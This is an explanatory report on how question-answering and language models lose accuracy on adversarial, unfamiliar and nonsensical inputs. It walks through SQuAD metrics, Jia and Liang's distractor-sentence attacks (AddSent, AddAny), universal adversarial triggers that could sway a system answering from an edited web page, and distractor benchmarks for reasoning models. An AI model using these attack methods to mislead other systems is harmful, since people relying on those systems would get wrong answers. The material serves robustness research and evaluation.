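# How question-answering models behave on adversarial, unfamiliar and nonsensical inputs

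## What is a question-answering model, and when does an input differ from its training data?

A question-answering model is a computer program that takes a question in ordinary language, often with a passage of text, and returns an answer. Its developers train it on many examples rather than writing rules for finding answers. They adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) until most of its answers to those examples are right, then test it on examples they held back. Such models have scored very well on these tests since about 2018, sometimes better than people. Since 2017, researchers have also tested them on inputs unlike the training examples, such as passages with a misleading sentence added, passages from newspapers or product reviews instead of an encyclopedia, and questions shortened until they are meaningless. Scores often fall on such inputs, and a model may answer a meaningless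 question as confidently as the original.

From 2016 to about 2020, most of the experiments covered in this report used extractive models, which answer by selecting a span (a run of consecutive words) from a passage that comes with the question. Later experiments mostly use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write the answer themselves.

### Selecting a span and writing an answer

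Most of the extractive work uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, hired crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight the answers in the text. The first release had 107,785 questions on 536 articles. Most later experiments use a revision, SQuAD 1.1, on which scores are much the same. In one example, the paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that falls under gravity. The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity", which a program can find only by connecting "causes" with "under".

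BiDAF, introduced in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016), is a typical extractive model. It converts every word of the passage and the question into a list of numbers, and computes a similarity score for each pair of a passage word and a question word. It uses these to score how well each passage word would serve as the start of the answer and how well it would serve as the end. The softmax function turns each set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across the passage. The model then returns the span with the largest product of its first word's start probability and its last word's end probability. If "gravity" had a start probability of 0.9 and an end probability of 0.8 (invented figures), its product would be 0.72, and the model would return it if no other span had a higher product. Training minimises the average of −log(start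 probability of the true first word) − log(end probability of the true last word), which falls as these two probabilities rise.

BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) kept this output stage almost unchanged and replaced most of what came before it. Its developers first trained it to fill in masked words in a very large body of text (pre-training), then trained it on SQuAD for three passes (fine-tuning). The best version, a combination of several models with some extra training data, reached an F1 score (explained below) of 93.2 on the SQuAD 1.1 test set, compared with 91.2 for people on the same leaderboard.

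The probabilities cover only the passage, so a model trained on SQuAD 1.1 always returns a span, whatever the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar et al., 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that look answerable but that the paragraph does not answer. For this version, the BERT team used a marker at the start of the input to represent "no answer". The model returns a span only when the span's score exceeds the marker's by a set margin.

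A large language model instead writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each picked after the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the user supplies documents or a search system fetches them, the task resembles SQuAD with a longer passage. Without documents, the model has to answer from what its parameters retain from training. It can write that the passage does not settle the question, which a SQuAD 1.1 model cannot, but it can also write an answer that appears in no document.

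### Exact match and F1

Rajpurkar and colleagues scored answers in two ways, and work on SQuAD has kept both. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the prediction, and

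F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

usually multiplied by 100. Where a question has several reference answers the best match counts, and a model's F1 is the average over all questions.

Two crowdworkers answered the same question differently, one with "monsoon trough" and the other with "movement of the monsoon trough". If a model returns the shorter answer and the longer one is the only reference, precision is 1 because both predicted words occur in the reference. Recall is 0.5 because the prediction contains two of the reference's four words, not counting "the". F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale, and exact match is 0.

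F1 compares words without accounting for meaning. If the reference is "gravity", the answer "not gravity" also scores 67. A language model that correctly answers "Precipitation falls because of gravity" scores 33, because four of its five words are not in the reference. F1 therefore suits extractive models much better than models that write their own answers.

Measured human performance also depends on who the humans are. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one crowdworker's answer as the prediction and the others as references, and got 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1. Most of the mismatches were over inessential words. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 95.1 F1 when the researchers answered about a thousand SQuAD questions themselves, after practising on 500 others. A model with an F1 of 93 would be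 above the first human baseline and below the second.

### Three departures from the training data

A statistical distribution specifies how likely each possible input is. For SQuAD, the distribution is in effect the procedure that made the dataset. Rajpurkar and colleagues took the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles that ranked highest by links from other articles, drew 536 at random, discarded short paragraphs, and had crowdworkers write questions in their own words. Training and test questions concern different articles, but the same procedure produced both. A high test score is therefore good evidence of how a model will do on further questions from that procedure, and much weaker evidence of how it will do on anything else. The effect of moving from the original distribution D to a new one D′ is the difference between the model's average error under each.

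Inputs can differ from D in different ways, and an idea from image research helps separate them. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) imagine an oracle that gives every input its true label, or marks it as garbage when no label applies.

In a natural shift, only the source of the text changes. The questions still have correct answers, and nobody has tried to mislead the model. Miller and colleagues repeated the SQuAD procedure on New York Times articles and other sources. In one passage, a writer recalls large families in his neighbourhood and mentions that Robert F. Kennedy had 11 children and was the seventh of nine. The question is "How many kids did Robert F. Kennedy have?" The "nine" could mislead a model, but it was already in the article.

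An adversarial change also leaves the oracle with an answer, but someone has chosen the input to make the model fail. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) started with a SQuAD paragraph about quarterbacks and a question asking who was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The BiDAF model correctly answered John Elway. When they added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", BiDAF changed its answer to Jeff Dean. They required that the altered example stay close to the original and that a person would still judge the original answer correct, since otherwise the model's new answer might not be an error. Across sixteen published models, adding sentences like this cut the average F1 by more than half.

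The oracle outputs "garbage" for a nonsensical input because no informed person could derive an answer from it. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested a model on a passage about how Nikola Tesla used $100,000 from John Jacob Astor IV to fund his Colorado Springs experiments. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a probability of 0.78. They then deleted the question's words one at a time until only "did" remained, and the model gave the same answer with a probability of 0.91. Exact match and F1 don't detect this failure because the answer still matches the reference.

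These categories can overlap. Feng and colleagues used the model itself to pick each word for deletion, so "did" is nonsensical and also, in a way, adversarial. Unanswerable questions differ from nonsensical ones like "did" because a person can explain why the passage doesn't answer them. For example, "Who patronized the monks in Las Vegas?" is a sensible question, but a passage about monks in Italy doesn't answer it.

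### Overstability and oversensitivity

Jia and Liang call a model oversensitive if it changes its answer when it should not, and overstable if it keeps its answer when it should change it. Adversarial images exploit oversensitivity. An attacker adds noise too faint for a person to notice, and the model's label changes. The counterpart for text is a paraphrase, but reliable paraphrases are hard to generate automatically because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Jia and Liang instead used edits that change the meaning, to exploit overstability. A person can see that "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" report different events, but an overstable model treats them as nearly interchangeable. A distractor (added text that looks relevant but does not answer the question) works because the model mistakes it for the sentence that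 does.

The labels cause some confusion because the model's answer in the quarterback example did change, from John Elway to Jeff Dean. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) therefore lists added distractors among the changes to which models are oversensitive. This label fits a comparison of the passage before and after the addition, since the right answer stayed the same and the model's answer changed. Jia and Liang instead compare the distractor with the sentence that answers the question, and call the model overstable because it failed to tell them apart. Their description is more informative because it identifies the cause and can be used to predict which sentences will work as distractors.

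Welbl and colleagues trained a BERT model on SQuAD 2.0, so it could return "no answer". When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed after the Spanish attack, it correctly answered San Mateo with 98% confidence. They then replaced part of the question so that the passage no longer answered it, and the model still returned San Mateo, with 99% confidence. They call this undersensitivity, which means the same as overstability.

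One model can have both faults. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) found that image networks were too sensitive to changes that do not matter for the task and too insensitive to many that do. The Chinese question-answering test set *DuReader_robust* (2020) has a separate part for each fault, and its baseline models' scores fell more on the part for overstability, the second fault.

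Making a model resist small changes to its input can also make it ignore changes that matter, at least in images of handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues examined a model that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep the same label under any pixel change below a fixed size. But some changes below that size turn a 3 into what people see as a 5. On images the researchers altered by hand in this way, the model agreed with people only 12% of the time. The same problem may arise in text, where a single word can reverse the meaning, though an experiment on digits does not establish this.

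### Confidence and calibration

Confidence can mean the probability that a model assigns to its answer, or the certainty that it states in words. Extractive models give only a probability. They calculate it by comparing the spans of one passage, so a span can reach 0.91 because every other span scored lower, even if the question makes no sense. For a large language model, the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "gravity" and "the force of gravity", split the answer's probability between them.

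Only models that generate text can state how certain they are. When asked how sure it is, a language model may write "I am 95% sure". It generates that sentence token by token, as it does the answer, and nothing forces the 95% to match the probability of the answer's tokens. An experiment on stated certainty therefore does not settle anything about token probabilities, or vice versa.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, of either kind, matches the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with a confidence of 0.9 and 50 with 0.6. If 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are right, the model is perfectly calibrated. If only 35 of the first group are right, its accuracy on that group is 0.7, so it is overconfident by 0.2. The expected calibration error is the average gap over all the questions, which here is (50 × 0.2 + 50 × 0) / 100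 = 0.1.

A well-calibrated model is not necessarily accurate or informative. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify which answers to reject. Coverage, the share of questions a system answers, and risk, its error rate on those questions, measure how well confidence does this. Calibration also depends on the questions, so a model that is well calibrated on Wikipedia questions may not be on Amazon reviews. On nonsensical inputs, the usual calibration calculation can mislead. In the Tesla example, the answer to "did" matched the reference, so a probability of 0.91 would count in the model's favour even though "did" is not a meaningful question.

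### When the training data is much of the web

The training distribution of an extractive model such as BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD includes its pre-training text as well as SQuAD's Wikipedia paragraphs and questions. *Support-BERT* (2020), which applies BERT to Microsoft's developer forums, describes that pre-training text as Wikipedia and a collection of books. BERT had therefore processed text from SQuAD's source before fine-tuning on SQuAD began.

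Developers of large language models pre-train them on a large part of the public web, then tune them on a far smaller set of examples that demonstrate how to follow instructions and when to decline. "Training distribution" can refer to either set. New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews fall outside the training data of a model trained only on SQuAD, but a web-trained model's data probably includes many of all three. Outsiders can rarely check, because companies seldom publish their full training data. That data may also include the test questions, a problem known as contamination.

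Researchers usually get around not knowing a model's training data by altering the questions or passages in an existing benchmark and reporting the difference between the two scores. Contamination can still distort this comparison, because a model that has memorised the original questions scores too high on them, which makes the drop look larger than it should. Nonsensical questions pose a different problem. The web contains plenty of garbled text, so a garbled question may not be very unusual as a string of words. Garbled questions followed by a reply that they make no sense are presumably rare there, so a model would have to see such examples mostly during the tuning stage.

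## What happens when misleading or irrelevant text is added to the passage?

The most studied adversarial change adds text to the passage and leaves the question and its answer the same. Later tests followed the example of Jia and Liang's 2017 test on SQuAD, the source of the Jeff Dean example. It used small extractive models, but researchers have since tried the same idea on large language models, adding irrelevant remarks to mathematics and economics problems and placing misleading documents beside a question. Most of those models also lose accuracy, by amounts that range from almost nothing to more than half.

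### Adversarial accuracy and AddSent

To measure accuracy under attack, Jia and Liang define an adversary as a function A. It takes a passage p, a question q and an answer a, and sometimes the model f as well, and returns an altered example. Adversarial accuracy is the average F1 over the altered examples instead of the original ones:

Adv(f) = (1/|D|) × Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

D is the test set, |D| is the number of questions in it, and v is the F1 score between the model's answer and the correct one. Unlike ordinary accuracy, adversarial accuracy depends on the adversary as well as the model and test set, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the procedure the adversary used.

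Jia and Liang require an altered example to be valid, meaning the original answer still holds, and close to the original. They give no measure of closeness, and avoid needing one by only ever adding one sentence, s, to the end of the paragraph, so that (p, q, a) becomes (p + s, q, a). The altered example is then valid as long as s doesn't contradict the correct answer. They chose the end because a sentence at the start would take the place of the topic sentence, and one in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

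Their main procedure, AddSent, writes the sentence in four steps. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It replaces names and numbers with a nearby word in GloVe, a system that represents words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If the program finds nothing to change, it gives up and returns the original example.
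2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and assigned one fake answer to each. For this question the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

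AddSent tests up to five remaining sentences on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The chosen sentence is odd, but a person can see that it is about NBC and foreign distribution, which the question does not ask about.

### Four procedures with different access to the model

AddSent requires only the model's answers to a few altered passages. AddOneSent requires no information about the model, because it adds one of the approved sentences at random. It relies on the guess that models will confuse sentences that share many words.

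AddAny doesn't require grammatical text and needs far more access to the model. It starts with ten random common English words and goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question. For each candidate, the model has to return its probabilities for all possible answers, which AddAny uses to calculate the expected F1, the average F1 of the answers weighted by their probabilities. It keeps the word that lowers the expected F1 most, and stops once the model's top answer has an F1 of 0. The top answer alone would give the search little guidance because changing a single word often leaves it the same, while the expected F1 moves a little with almost every change.

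AddCommon is the same search without the words from the question. Jia and Liang ran all four procedures on single and ensemble versions of two extractive models, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. (An ensemble combines the outputs of several trained copies.)

| Procedure | Text added to the paragraph | Access to the model | Average F1 of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence at random | None | about 43 |
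| AddSent | The most damaging of up to five approved sentences | Its answer to each | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Probabilities for all answers, many times over | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Ten words, including words from the question | Probabilities for all answers, many times over | 6.7 |

AddAny lowered scores more than AddCommon because it also drew on the question's own words, which evidently attract the models strongly. But AddCommon still lowered the average score by about 30 points by adding ten common words in a meaningless order, without deliberately including any from the question.

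### Sixteen models and a human comparison

Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve more published models that they had not used while developing it. Each test used the same 1,000 randomly chosen SQuAD questions. Every model's score fell, and the average F1 across all sixteen models dropped from 75.4 to 36.4. A model's ordinary score was a poor predictor of its score under attack. The ensemble version of ReasoNet had the highest ordinary score, 81.1, but fell to 39.4, while the single version of Mnemonic Reader fell from 78.5 to 46.6. Jia and Liang suggest that Mnemonic Reader did better because one of its layers relates distant parts of the passage to each other, which may help it find all the evidence for the right answer.

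People also did worse on the altered paragraphs. Three crowdworkers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. Their F1 was 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 79.5 under AddSent. But AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions, and if five groups of people answer even the same unaltered question, there is a fair chance that one group will make a mistake. AddOneSent avoids this effect by using a single version. On it, people scored 89.2, a fall of 3.4 points, while the sixteen models averaged 46.6, a fall of nearly 29 points. Most of the models' loss therefore does not come from picking the worst of five.

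Models and people also made different kinds of error. When a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one under AddSent, its new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. This suggests that most of the people's errors were ordinary mistakes. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the added sentences that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble. Only one could count as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with the related word "Islamic". The other 99 met the validity condition.

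### Why some questions held up

The models did better on short questions. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question. The added sentence still closely resembles a long question because many words remain, but changing one important word in a short question may leave almost nothing in common. The model still failed on some short questions. For "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

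The models also did better when the passage repeated the question's wording. A four-word phrase from the question appeared in the original passage for 41.5% of the ensemble's successes and 21.0% of its failures. So even many of the successes may come from matching words, because the original passage matched the question better than the distractor did. That would fit Jia and Liang's diagnosis of overstability.

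If so, a sentence that fools one model should often fool another, and they found that AddSent sentences often did. The single BiDAF model scored 40.3 on AddSent sentences chosen to mislead the single Match-LSTM model, compared with 45.7 on randomly chosen sentences and 34.3 on sentences chosen against BiDAF itself. The word sequences from AddAny transferred much less well. Those that reduced the single BiDAF model to 4.8 left the single Match-LSTM model at 58.4. The grammatical sentences seem to exploit a weakness that the models share, whereas much of what AddAny finds is specific to one model's parameters.

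Nonsense text can transfer to other models if it is designed to work on many passages. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for one short, fixed text that would lead a SQuAD model to a chosen wrong answer when added to any paragraph. Using full access to a simple BiDAF model, they found texts that worked on close to half of its "who", "when" and "where" questions. Some also worked on models with different designs, but one that succeeded on nearly half of the "who" questions for BiDAF almost always failed on another model. Wallace and colleagues conclude from the words in these texts that SQuAD models relied heavily on the type of question and the words next to a possible answer. Once someone has found such a text, using it requires no access to the target model, so anyone able to edit a web page could in principle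 influence a system that answers from it.

### Models with pre-training

Jia and Liang tested models that had learned mostly from SQuAD itself. BERT was pre-trained on far more text, but its score also dropped sharply on adversarial questions. In *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019), Zhou, Huang and Zhu trained three models on ordinary SQuAD questions, then tested them on other ordinary questions and on answerable adversarial ones drawn from AddSent. The older R-Net fell from 74.9 to 37.9 F1, Mnemonic Reader from 76.5 to 41.9, and BERT from 82.7 to 48.8. BERT scored highest on both sets but lost about 34 points, much like the other two.

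*Power in Numbers* (2024) reports a replication with ELECTRA-Small, a compact pre-trained model. Adding one adversarial sentence to each paragraph halved the model's F1 on SQuAD. Training on such sentences raises scores, but Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF lost most of the benefit when they changed the form of the sentences.

### Irrelevant remarks in mathematics problems

Large language models do not have to copy their answer from the passage, so a distractor must do more than offer a plausible wrong span to mislead them. The models can still use the distracting text in their reasoning. Early tests of this used arithmetic word problems, which have a single correct answer and need no outside knowledge.

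In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to grade-school problems, and accuracy fell sharply under every prompting method they tried. Accuracy improved when they had the model solve each problem several times and used the most common answer (a method called self-consistency), and when they instructed it to ignore irrelevant information.

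A year later, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder version called GSM-NoOp. The paper turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, into templates that a program can fill with new names and numbers. GSM-NoOp adds a remark that looks relevant but has no effect on the calculation ("no-op" is short for "no operation"). In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both OpenAI's o1-mini and the much smaller Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

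Every strong model was much less accurate than on the same templates without the remark. Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%, GPT-4o from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview, one of the first models that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, from 92.7% to 77.4%. Adding eight worked solutions to the same problem before the question, with different numbers and without the remark, made little difference for several models, but some models that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues take the results as evidence that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

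Some of the problems are less clear than the one about kiwis. In one, a customer buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items and answered $39. A careful person might do the same, because an "if" clause attached to a question normally affects the answer. Part of the drop may therefore come from examples that do not meet Jia and Liang's validity condition, although the kiwi problem does meet it and a strong model still got it wrong.

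*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tested whether misleading remarks lower accuracy because of their content or just because they add words. It used a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to write new irrelevant clauses for the GSM-Symbolic templates, along with neutral filler clauses for comparison. Filler without digits had no measurable effect on accuracy. Filler containing a number lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points when the models answered directly and 5.2 when they worked step by step. The misleading clauses lowered it by about 1.5 times and twice as much respectively, or roughly 10 points in both cases. Extra length therefore does not explain the loss in these short problems. An irrelevant number lowers accuracy, and it does so more when it seems to call for an operation.

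*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines where the reasoning goes wrong. The researchers generated problems from graphs that specify how each quantity depends on the others, so they knew which steps a solution needs and could add irrelevant quantities in a controlled way. These additions affected both which steps the models chose and the arithmetic within those steps.

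### Do models that reason at length ignore distractors?

A model that works through a problem before answering may notice that a remark is irrelevant. Results on GSM-NoOp give some support to this idea, since o1-preview lost about 15 points and GPT-4o lost about 32. But the two models differ in other ways too, and a larger experiment in 2026 did not find the same advantage.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer, and made a second version of each by adding an irrelevant passage. The passage added a median of 37 words to problems with a median length of 226. He gave both versions to 38 language models, with and without a request to explain the answer, and ran each combination five times, for 45,600 planned responses. Another language model, Grok 4.3, graded them, and a second grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed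 with it on 97.6% of a sample. The problems appear in no public source, so the drop in accuracy is unlikely to come from models having memorised the originals.

The irrelevant passage lowered the probability of a correct final answer by 12.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. When the models had to explain their answers, for example, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 49.1%. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points both with and without the passage, so the gap did not narrow. Akimitsu sorted the models into those that reason at length by default, those that can but do not by default, and those that have no such mode. The loss did not differ detectably between the groups. With only 38 models across the three groups, a modest difference could have been missed, but reasoning at length is unlikely to protect accuracy by a large amount on this kind of problem.

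Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the added passage, and the most affected lost 27.3 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved, by 0.2 points, which is well within the margin of error. On average, the models rated the altered problems as easier than the originals, although they got more of them wrong. Students also lose marks to red herrings, so a 12-point drop does not by itself show that models are easier to distract than people. Jia and Liang answered that question for SQuAD by testing people as well.

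Akimitsu's passages suited their problems, but Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, also tried text unrelated to the question. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, takes questions from 11 existing datasets and presents each in four ways: alone, with a random document, with a random conversation from a chat log, or with a "hard negative", a passage that a language model wrote to resemble relevant material. They tested seven reasoning models, all from 2025, on 2,766 questions in each condition.

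Lee and colleagues report that the average score fell by as much as 80%. That figure is for the weakest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and it is based on the harmonic mean, which the lowest scores dominate. With hard negatives, this model's score on one test of tool use fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and that test alone pulls the harmonic mean down to 6.3. The ordinary mean of its 11 scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, or by about 45%, which is still a large loss.

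On reasoning problems, some of the stronger models lost little. When a hard negative accompanied each problem on AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b went from 93.0 to 90.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 87.7 to 83.2. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth more than three points. But DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 76.0 to 41.4. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 72.0, while gpt-oss-120b lost only 3 points. NoisyBench adds a whole document or conversation, which may explain why random text did harm here while the single clause of filler in the mathematics problems did not.

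Longer reasoning does not reliably help, perhaps partly because the distractor gets into the reasoning. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) studied models that take both images and text. As the number of irrelevant sentences rose from one to four, the average length of the model's reasoning rose from 2,558 to 3,181 words, and 89% of the increase was in sentences that mentioned a distractor. The proposed explanation is that once the model repeats a distractor, the distractor becomes part of the text that later steps build on. Irrelevant objects in the image lowered accuracy without making the reasoning longer.

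Lee and colleagues report that, with distractors present, accuracy fell as the reasoning got longer. This does not establish that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because models also tend to write more on questions that are hard for them.

### Misleading documents and long contexts

Many question-answering systems now search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The results often include documents that are on the right topic but do not answer the question, so distractors appear even without an attacker.

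*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) was an early test of a strong language model on misleading paragraphs. The questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, and the test added fake paragraphs that formed a plausible alternative chain of facts. On 250 examples, GPT-4's F1 score fell by 7.2 points with two fake paragraphs (from 87.1 to 79.9) and by 14.1 with four (from 91.1 to 77.0). GPT-4 was more resistant than the other language models tested. Self-consistency, one of the remedies from Shi and colleagues, recovered at most 4.2 points for the Llama-2 models.

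NoisyBench includes three datasets of this type. The scores of three of the larger models vary a lot with the model, dataset and distractor.

| Model and dataset | Question alone | Random document | Random conversation | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SealQA | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Musique | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
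| gpt-oss-120b, SealQA | 60.4 | 53.4 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Musique | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, SealQA | 60.4 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, MultihopRAG | 70.0 | 41.0 | 65.3 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, Musique | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |

Unrelated text barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on these datasets, but hard negatives cut its score by more than half on two of them. This resembles Jia and Liang's result, in that text does the most damage when it looks like an answer. The pattern doesn't always hold, since a random document hurt DeepSeek-R1-0528 far more than a hard negative did on MultihopRAG. Models also differed on the same dataset, with Gemini 2.5 Pro falling to 33.0 on MultihopRAG while gpt-oss-120b lost fewer than 5 points.

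The hard negatives again raise the question of whether the original answer still holds. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that might help a model, but this does not ensure that the answer remains valid. If a distractor plainly states a false fact and the reader cannot tell which document is reliable, following the distractor is not clearly a reading error. Some of the largest drops may partly reflect this problem, which is less serious for mathematics, where the reader can check the answer independently.

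Lee and colleagues built agents, which let a model plan several steps and use search tools and calculators, and compared them with the same models working alone. The agents did better on clean questions but worse when there were distractors. They attribute the worse results to agents treating tool outputs as reliable, so that a mistaken idea from one step carries over into the next and prompts more irrelevant searches.

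Adding passages, even useful ones, can make small models less accurate. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, answered 200 questions from memory with an exact match score of 24.0%. With passages from a standard keyword search it scored 16.5%, and every other search method tested also lowered its score. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, passages containing the right answer made the models lose previously correct answers about as often as irrelevant passages did. Telling a 3-billion-parameter model that it could rely on its own knowledge did not restore its original score. The drop for Llama-3.1-8B amounts to 15 questions, and exact match penalizes long answers, which a model may be more likely to write when given a passage.

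*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found a much smaller effect when it measured the score that Llama-3.1-8B gives to the correct next word of a simple factual sentence. Irrelevant text or random tokens before the sentence lowered that score slightly, but not in the version of the model tuned to follow instructions. Related text sometimes helped even though it did not contain the answer. For example, the model's top continuations for "In Argentina, people speak the language of" were words such as "love" and "football", but after a sentence saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian, they became "Spanish" and similar words. Whether added text distracts the model therefore depends on what the model would have answered without it.

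Longer inputs can expose a model to more irrelevant text. A common test, the "needle in a haystack", hides one fact in a long text and asks the model for it. Lee and colleagues note that Gemini 1.5, which accepts a million tokens, achieved near-perfect recall on such tests in 2024. They also cite 2025 work by Hong and colleagues on "context rot", a decline in performance as the input grows. According to Lee and colleagues, most benchmarks for long inputs follow the needle design, and few test reasoning with distracting material. In the simplest form of the test, nothing else in the text resembles the answer, so even a perfect score is little evidence of how the model would do if the text also contained several plausible wrong answers.

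## How much accuracy is lost on text from a new source when nobody is attacking?

Scores also fall on ordinary text from a new source. Models trained on SQuAD lost about 4 F1 points on questions about newspaper articles and about 17 on questions about product reviews, while people lost at most 3. Current language models are trained on far more kinds of English text, so researchers now look for losses mostly in languages with little written material online, in specialist fields, and in facts newer than the training data.

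### Separating overfitting from unfamiliar text

A model can score lower on new questions for reasons unrelated to the new text. By 2020, researchers had been submitting models to the SQuAD leaderboard for almost four years and tended to keep whatever raised the score on the same hidden test set. A model selected this way may fit the quirks of that set, which is called adaptive overfitting. Miller and colleagues designed their experiment to separate this from the effect of a new source.

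They start from an original test set S, a sample from the distribution D, and a new test set S′, a sample from D′. L(S) is the model's average error on the questions in S, and L(D) is the error it would have on an unlimited supply of questions from D. L(S′) and L(D′) are the same quantities for the new source. The difference between the two test results then splits into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

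- L(S) − L(D) is the adaptivity gap. It is negative if repeated use of S has made the model look better than it is.
- L(D) − L(D′) is the distribution gap, the effect of the new source itself.
- L(D′) − L(S′) is the generalization gap, which comes from the luck of which questions ended up in S′. It is usually small, because nobody has tuned a model on S′.

Suppose a model has an error of 10% on the original test set S, 11% on the distribution D that S was drawn from, 20% on the new distribution D′ and 20.3% on the new test set S′ (invented figures). The error rises by 10.3 points from S to S′, of which 1 point is due to overfitting, 9 to the new source and 0.3 to chance. The errors on D and D′ can't be observed directly, so new test sets had to be chosen to isolate each part.

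They therefore repeated the SQuAD procedure on four sources: 48 more Wikipedia articles from the list SQuAD had used, New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Each set has about 8,000 to 10,000 questions. They matched the passage lengths to SQuAD's and gave crowdworkers nearly the same instructions, interface and pay. Then they ran more than 100 models from the leaderboard on all four sets, exactly as their developers had submitted them.

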